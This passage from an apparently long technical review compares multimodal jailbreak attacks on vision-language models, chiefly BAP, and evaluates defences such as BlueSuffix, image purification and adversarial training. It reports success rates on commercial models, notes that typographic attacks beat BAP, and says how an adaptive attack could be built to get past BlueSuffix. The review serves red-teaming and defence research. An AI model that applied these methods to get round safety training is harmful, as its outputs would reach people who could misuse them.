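| Mean ASR (%) | BAP | IDEATOR | MML | FC Attack | CS-DJ |
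|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.91 | 8.82 | 56.19 | 70.82 | 77.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.64 | 32.55 | 2.82 | 63.45 | 74.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.73 | 26.09 | 14.64 | 67.45 | 78.45 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.91 | 30.45 | 76.03 | 61.00 | 78.82 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.09 | 37.82 | 84.64 | 71.36 | 83.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.36 | 52.64 | 43.38 | 37.00 | 66.18 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.00 | 27.36 | 96.09 | 18.91 | 51.35 |

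Gemma is an open model from Google, and the other six are commercial. Gallivanone and colleagues list Gemma under white-box testing because they ran it on their own machines. They did not build any attacks on it, so all seven rows show transfer from other models.

BAP still succeeded on every model, at rates from 8% to 49%. With 1,100 attacks, sampling error is about three percentage points, so the large differences between models are not due to chance. Newer versions were more vulnerable. BAP succeeded more than five times as often on Opus 4.7 as on Opus 4.6, and three times as often on GPT-5.5 as on GPT-5.4.

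Opus 4.7 was weaker than Opus 4.6 against only some of the attacks. IDEATOR's success rate also rose, but MML's fell from 56% to 3%, and the rates for FC Attack and CS-DJ changed little. Opus 4.6 had resisted the two attacks that keep the request in the text but was vulnerable to all three that put it in the image. Its protection may therefore have depended on recognising harmful wording, though the experiment does not test that directly.

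Typographic attacks generally scored higher than BAP. The exceptions were MML on Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and FC Attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma, where BAP led by only one and three points respectively. CS-DJ beat BAP on all seven models, by 28 to 70 points. Typographic attacks need no gradients, so an attacker usually gains nothing from BAP's compute-intensive image optimisation on current commercial models.

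BAP and IDEATOR have the same average ASR across the seven models, 30.8%. Like BAP, IDEATOR uses a language model to reword the request, but it makes its pictures without calculating gradients. An attack can therefore do as well as BAP on these models without an adversarial image. The comparison is not a controlled test of what BAP's image adds, because the attacks differ in other ways, including IDEATOR's use of conversations with several turns.

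BAP's success varied even more on the open models, from 22% on Gemma and 27% on LLaVA-1.6 to 68% on Ministral-3-14B. Gallivanone and colleagues describe BAP's success rates as ranging from 30% to 50%, but six of the 15 models in their own results fall outside that range. The models they had used to generate attacks were not clearly more vulnerable than the others. BAP averaged 43% on those six models and 39% on the three open models they had not used. Images that worked only on their source model would raise that model's success rate, but only to a limited extent, because each of the six contributed only part of the test set.

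LLaVA's low rate is surprising because the model is older and built on Vicuna, which has weak safeguards. A weaker model may struggle to understand an elaborate request and so give a useless answer. CS-DJ, which requires the model to combine several pictures, succeeded on LLaVA only 6% of the time. A low transfer rate can therefore result from limited ability as well as from good safety training.

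### How far to trust the PHANTOM rates

A single automated judge, Abel-24-HarmClassifier, classified which answers counted as successful attacks, and nobody checked the answers by hand. As in the original experiments, the same judge also guided BAP's rewording loop, so its mistakes could raise the success rates. Gallivanone and colleagues advise reading the rates as comparisons under this judge rather than as absolute measures of harm.

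They also found that recent models rarely comply outright. Harmful content more often appears inside a longer answer that includes harmless context and argument, and the judge can count such an answer as a success. The 43.64% for Opus 4.7 therefore doesn't mean the model fully carried out 44% of the requests. A model that tries to answer carefully can score worse than one that refuses.

Empty replies, which probably come from content filters around the model, counted as failed attacks. The Claude models returned by far the most empty replies and the GPT models the fewest, with Gemini in between. The rates therefore describe the whole commercial service rather than the model alone, and part of the difference between companies may come from their filters.

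The version of BAP in these tests also differs from the original. Gallivanone and colleagues ran about 200 PGD steps instead of 3,000 and started from varied photographs instead of one panda. For the rewording, they replaced ChatGPT with a small Qwen model altered not to refuse requests. The shorter optimisation may have weakened the images, while the altered model may have improved the wording.

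After early tests, the team generated more attacks on the models whose attacks transferred best, which probably raised the reported success rates. But they sent the commercial models finished attacks, without rerunning the rewording loop on those models. An attacker who reran it could adapt the wording to the target's refusals, so the reported rates may understate what the full method can achieve.

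The advice questions that inflated BAP's original averages matter less here. The category that contains medical, legal and financial advice makes up 160 of the 1,100 attacks, and leaving it out changes BAP's average on each of the seven models by at most about two points. BAP did best in more clearly harmful categories. It succeeded on 74% of cybersecurity requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68% of requests to GPT-5.5 about criminal and economic risks. The Claude models were much more resistant to requests about physical harm. BAP succeeded on 12% of these with Opus 4.8, compared with 65% of requests about criminal and economic risks.

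PHANTOM has no results for the original requests without an attack, so its rates do not show how much BAP increased harmful answers on any of these models. The team also did not send the reworded requests with unaltered photographs, which would have separated the effect of the image from that of the wording.

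## Which defences have been tested against BAP?

Defences against BAP can target the altered image, the reworded request, or the model itself. Ye and colleagues divide defences into those added during training and those that work while the model is in use, for example by cleaning inputs or checking answers. Zhao and colleagues ran the most extensive test against BAP, comparing their own defence, BlueSuffix, with six alternatives.

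### How BlueSuffix works

BlueSuffix changes the user's image and text before they reach the VLM, so that the VLM can more easily recognise a harmful request and refuse it. It does not block requests itself. It needs no access to the VLM's weights, so a company could put it in front of a commercial model.

The first of its three parts cleans the image with a diffusion model, a network that has learned to remove noise from pictures. Zhao and colleagues used the one released with DiffPure, a purification method from 2022. The process starts by adding random noise in small steps:

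xₛ = √αₛ · xₛ₋₁ + √(1 − αₛ) · ε

Here xₛ is the image after s steps, ε is fresh random noise, and αₛ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the previous image is kept. After enough steps, the noise hides the fine pattern that PGD computed, but the larger shapes in the photograph remain visible. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step and fills in the lost detail with detail typical of ordinary pictures. To a person, the cleaned image looks almost the same as the attacker's.

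The second part is a language model, GPT-4o in the main tests, which restates the request in more detail without changing its meaning. In the published example, it also adds a warning that the request may be malicious. This counteracts BAP's rewording. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model, worked about as well.

The third part is a version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, that appends a short hint or reminder to the restated request. Zhao and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning: the model tries out suffixes, receives a score for each and shifts towards those that score well. The training objective is to

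maximise E[ R(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

π is the suffix model, and y is the VLM's answer to the cleaned image and the restated request with the suffix attached. The reward R(y) is 1 if the judge, again GPT-4o, rates the answer harmless and 0 if not. E is the average over the suffixes that the model produces. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π_ref, the original GPT-2, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away. The penalty keeps the model from repeating only a few high-scoring phrases.

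The objective gives the full reward for a refusal and has no term that rewards helpful answers, so only the penalty discourages suffixes that make the VLM refuse everything, and it does so indirectly.

### The defences compared

The table gives BAP's ASR on MM-SafetyBench under each defence. For Gemini, the attack used an image built on LLaVA.

| ASR of BAP (%) | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
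|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 61.02 | 62.26 | 58.48 | 40.98 |
| Image purification (DiffPure) | 32.47 | 22.83 | 25.25 | 2.73 |
| Safety prompt | 28.36 | 21.42 | 22.68 | 2.22 |
| Purification and safety prompt | 11.84 | 16.07 | 19.29 | 2.92 |
| VLGuard | 21.67 | – | – | – |
| R2D2 | 46.55 | 34.94 | 35.00 | – |
| CAT | 41.85 | 40.89 | 25.89 | – |
| BlueSuffix | 4.65 | 9.37 | 6.78 | 0.47 |

A safety prompt is a standing instruction that accompanies every request. The version tested here was optimised to push the model's internal representation of a request towards refusal. The next three defences retrain the model. VLGuard fine-tunes a VLM on examples of safe and unsafe requests with images. R2D2 and CAT use adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. R2D2 uses a constantly updated pool of attack prompts, while CAT directly perturbs the numerical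 representation of the text.

BlueSuffix did best on every model, and on LLaVA it let through fewer than half as many attacks as the next best defence. Its advantage there depended on having all three parts. Restating the request alone reduced the ASR to 22.4%, the suffix alone reduced it to 22.6%, and pairs of parts reduced it to between 15% and 20%. A plain combination of purification and a safety prompt did better than any of those pairs. The sharp improvement with all three may be partly because the suffix model was trained on inputs that the other two parts had already cleaned.

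Zhao and colleagues also found that restating a request without adding the suffix sometimes produced a stronger jailbreak than the original.

All the reductions may be somewhat exaggerated, since some attacks that had worked once would fail when sent again, even without a defence. Zhao and colleagues do not report testing for this.

### Why protecting one kind of input leaves the other open

Image purification leaves the text of a prompt unchanged. On LLaVA, the text-only attack AutoDAN succeeded on 80% of requests both with and without it. Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, also found that an image defence didn't help against text attacks, nor a text defence against image attacks. One family of text attacks succeeded 68% of the time against a version of LLaVA with a hardened image encoder, compared with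 64% against the ordinary model. FigStep, a typographic attack, succeeded 37% of the time with a defensive text prefix and 36% without it.

The division is not always clear-cut, because the language model processes the picture and the words together. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on LLaVA, a safety prompt reduced the success rate of Qi's adversarial image only slightly, from 57.5% to 50%, but it cut the success rate of Niu's image from 75% to 34%, more than purification did.

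Results for CAT and R2D2 suggest that BAP's rewording is hard to defend against. On LLaVA, CAT cut the success rate of Qi's attack from 57.5% to 5%, but BAP's only from 61% to 42%. R2D2 showed the same pattern. These defences train a model to refuse harmful requests in plain words, as in Qi's attack, but BAP disguises the request. The choice of questions may also explain some of the gap, since the BAP test included the political and advice scenarios, where attacks succeed easily.

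Combining purification with the safety prompt helped less than expected on MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP. If the two defences worked independently, the share of attacks that got past both would be the product of the shares that got past each. That predicts an ASR of 8% on MiniGPT-4 and 10% on InstructBLIP, but the measured rates were 16% and 19%, so the defences seem to have stopped many of the same attacks. On LLaVA, the measured rate was 12%, slightly better than the predicted rate of about 15%.

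Combining the two defences brought no benefit on Gemini, where either one alone had already cut BAP's success rate to under 3%. This held for images built on each of the three open models. Zhao and colleagues attribute the result to Gemini's stronger safety training, which helps it recognise a harmful request with only a little help from a defence. A simple defence may be enough to stop BAP in its original form on a well-protected model. BlueSuffix reduced the rate further, to below 0.5%.

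### The cost to harmless requests

A defence that made a model refuse everything would score perfectly on these tests, so Zhao and colleagues sent LLaVA 500 ordinary instructions, each with a harmless picture, and had GPT-4o judge whether the answers dealt with them properly. The share that did was 81.6% without a defence, 78.0% with BlueSuffix, 78.8% with purification, 74.8% with the safety prompt, and 74.0% with purification and the safety prompt together.

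The loss of 3.6 percentage points is small, and with 500 requests some of it could be due to chance. But the text of the requests came from AlpacaEval, a text-only test set, and the pictures were added afterwards. Most of the requests could presumably be answered without the picture, so the test would miss much of the harm that purification does to tasks such as reading small print.

Lu and colleagues measured a somewhat larger drop in performance on LLaVA-Bench, a test of visual question answering. BlueSuffix lowered LLaVA's accuracy from 54.5% to 49.1% and that of two other open models by about five points. BlueSuffix also adds a diffusion process and two language-model calls to every request, including harmless ones.

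### How robust is BlueSuffix?

Zhao and colleagues trained the suffix model on BAP attacks covering all 13 topics of MM-SafetyBench and tested it on attacks covering the same topics. They do not mention keeping any prompts back for the test. Training could stop once more than 95% of answers were safe, and almost the same share of LLaVA's answers, 95.35%, were safe in the test. GPT-4o judged the answers in both training and testing, so suffixes that exploited its mistakes would have looked successful in both.

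The suffix model had not trained on RedTeam-2K, so a test on that set addresses much of this concern. BlueSuffix cut BAP's success rate from 80.20% to 7.05% on LLaVA, from 82.20% to 14.90% on MiniGPT-4 and from 77.05% to 9.60% on InstructBLIP. On Gemini, the rate fell from just over 50% to about 2.5%. The defence therefore worked on other VLMs even though the suffix model had learned only from LLaVA's answers.

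In the same test, the original requests with unaltered pictures succeeded against BlueSuffix 8.00% of the time on LLaVA, 16.95% on MiniGPT-4 and 10.10% on InstructBLIP, slightly more often than BAP did. BlueSuffix had therefore removed BAP's entire advantage over the unaltered requests. The remaining failures reflect these models' weak safety training more than the attack.

It is less clear whether BlueSuffix stops attacks it was not trained on. Zhao and colleagues report a success rate of zero for four other attacks, two on images and two on text. Lu and colleagues, who proposed a competing defence, found that text attacks built on ready-made templates still succeeded 65% of the time on LLaVA with BlueSuffix, compared with 69% without it. They suggest that the defence fails when the language model doesn't restate the request properly. They used Llama 3 for that step, but Zhao and colleagues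 had found little difference between Llama 3 and GPT-4o. They also used a different judge. BlueSuffix did much better against persuasive rewordings, which are more like BAP's second stage, cutting their success rate from 25% to 5%.

Zhao and colleagues tested BlueSuffix on LLaVA against an adaptive attack, which is designed to survive a known defence. They ran BAP again on inputs that BlueSuffix had already cleaned, then sent the results back through BlueSuffix. The average ASR rose only from 4.65% to 5.64%, with larger increases for illegal activity (6.19% to 9.28%) and physical harm (4.86% to 8.33%).

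This is a weak adaptive attack. Running BAP on a cleaned image produces a new perturbation, but nothing in the description suggests that the optimisation accounted for the second round of cleaning. The diffusion model could therefore remove the new pattern much as it removed the old one. A stronger test would optimise both the image and the wording against BlueSuffix and the VLM as a single system. The published result shows that repeating BAP does not defeat the defence, but it provides little evidence of how well the defence would withstand an attack designed to bypass it.

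### Adversarial training

Lu and colleagues built resistance into the VLM itself. Their method, ProEAT (also known as E2AT), extends the adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues had formulated for image classifiers:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The model f has weights θ, x is an input, y is the desired output, and L is the error, averaged over the training examples. The inner step finds the perturbation δ, within a fixed size limit, that causes the largest error. The outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Training alternates between the two, so the attacks are repeatedly refitted to the model's current weaknesses.

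Lu and colleagues covered both kinds of input by altering images with PGD and adding adversarial suffixes to 520 AdvBench requests with Greedy Coordinate Gradient. They trained the connector and the language model to refuse these combinations while still answering ordinary questions. During training, they adjusted the weight on each goal according to the size of its recent errors.

Lu and colleagues tested BAP only briefly. On LLaVA, it succeeded in 68 of 100 attempts before the training and 2 of 100 after it. With a sample of that size, the true success rate after training could be as high as about 7%. The rate fell this far even though the training images had a perturbation budget of 8/255, a quarter of BAP's. Two of the researchers also co-wrote the BAP paper, so they probably implemented the attack correctly.

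They call this an adaptive attack but do not explain how they adapted it. The result is strong evidence if they built a new image and new wordings against the retrained model, but much weaker evidence if they reused attacks built on the original LLaVA, because adversarial images often fail after even small changes to a model.

LLaVA stayed useful after the training, and its accuracy on LLaVA-Bench rose from 54.5% to 57.7%. An earlier variant, which trained the model to refuse with the same sentence every time, lowered accuracy to 50.5% because the model began refusing legitimate questions. Unlike BlueSuffix, adversarial training requires access to the model's weights, so only the developer can apply it to a commercial model.

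### Defences tested only on related attacks

The broadest comparison of defences, *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), reports no success rates for BAP, with or without a defence. Its toolbox has 13 attacks and 15 defences, and the paper lists BAP among the attacks implemented. The defence tests used four other attacks, and BlueSuffix was not among the defences.

Those tests include a kind of defence that Zhao and colleagues left out, which checks the model's answer instead of the input. This might work against BAP, because a harmful answer can be recognised however well the attacker disguised the request. On GPT-4o, the typographic attack MML succeeded 56.6% of the time without a defence. A safety prompt reduced that to 37.9%, while MLLM-Protector, which detects and rewrites harmful answers, reduced it to 0.3%. Against CS-DJ, however, MLLM-Protector only reduced the success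 rate from 23.0% to 14.9%, and several input checks did much better. The best defence depended on the attack, so these figures can't replace a test on BAP.

*The Safety Reminder* (2025) describes a learned prompt that cut the success rate of adversarial images on LLaVA-1.5 from 94.17% to 3.59%. An ordinary learned prompt, trained on a safety dataset, defended well against harmful requests but did not generalise to adversarial images. A defence that works against either BAP's image or its text may likewise fail against the other.

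Defences published in 2026 also seem to have been tested on attacks other than BAP. *MMAligner* (2026) reports strong results against templates, FigStep and persuasive rewordings, and includes an adaptive test. *GuardAlign* (2026) tests adaptive attackers on MM-SafetyBench. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) covers newer models, and its defence cut FigStep's success rate on a small Qwen3-VL from 28.0% to 10.5%. Gallivanone and colleagues tested BAP on the commercial models of 2026 without adding a defence of their own.
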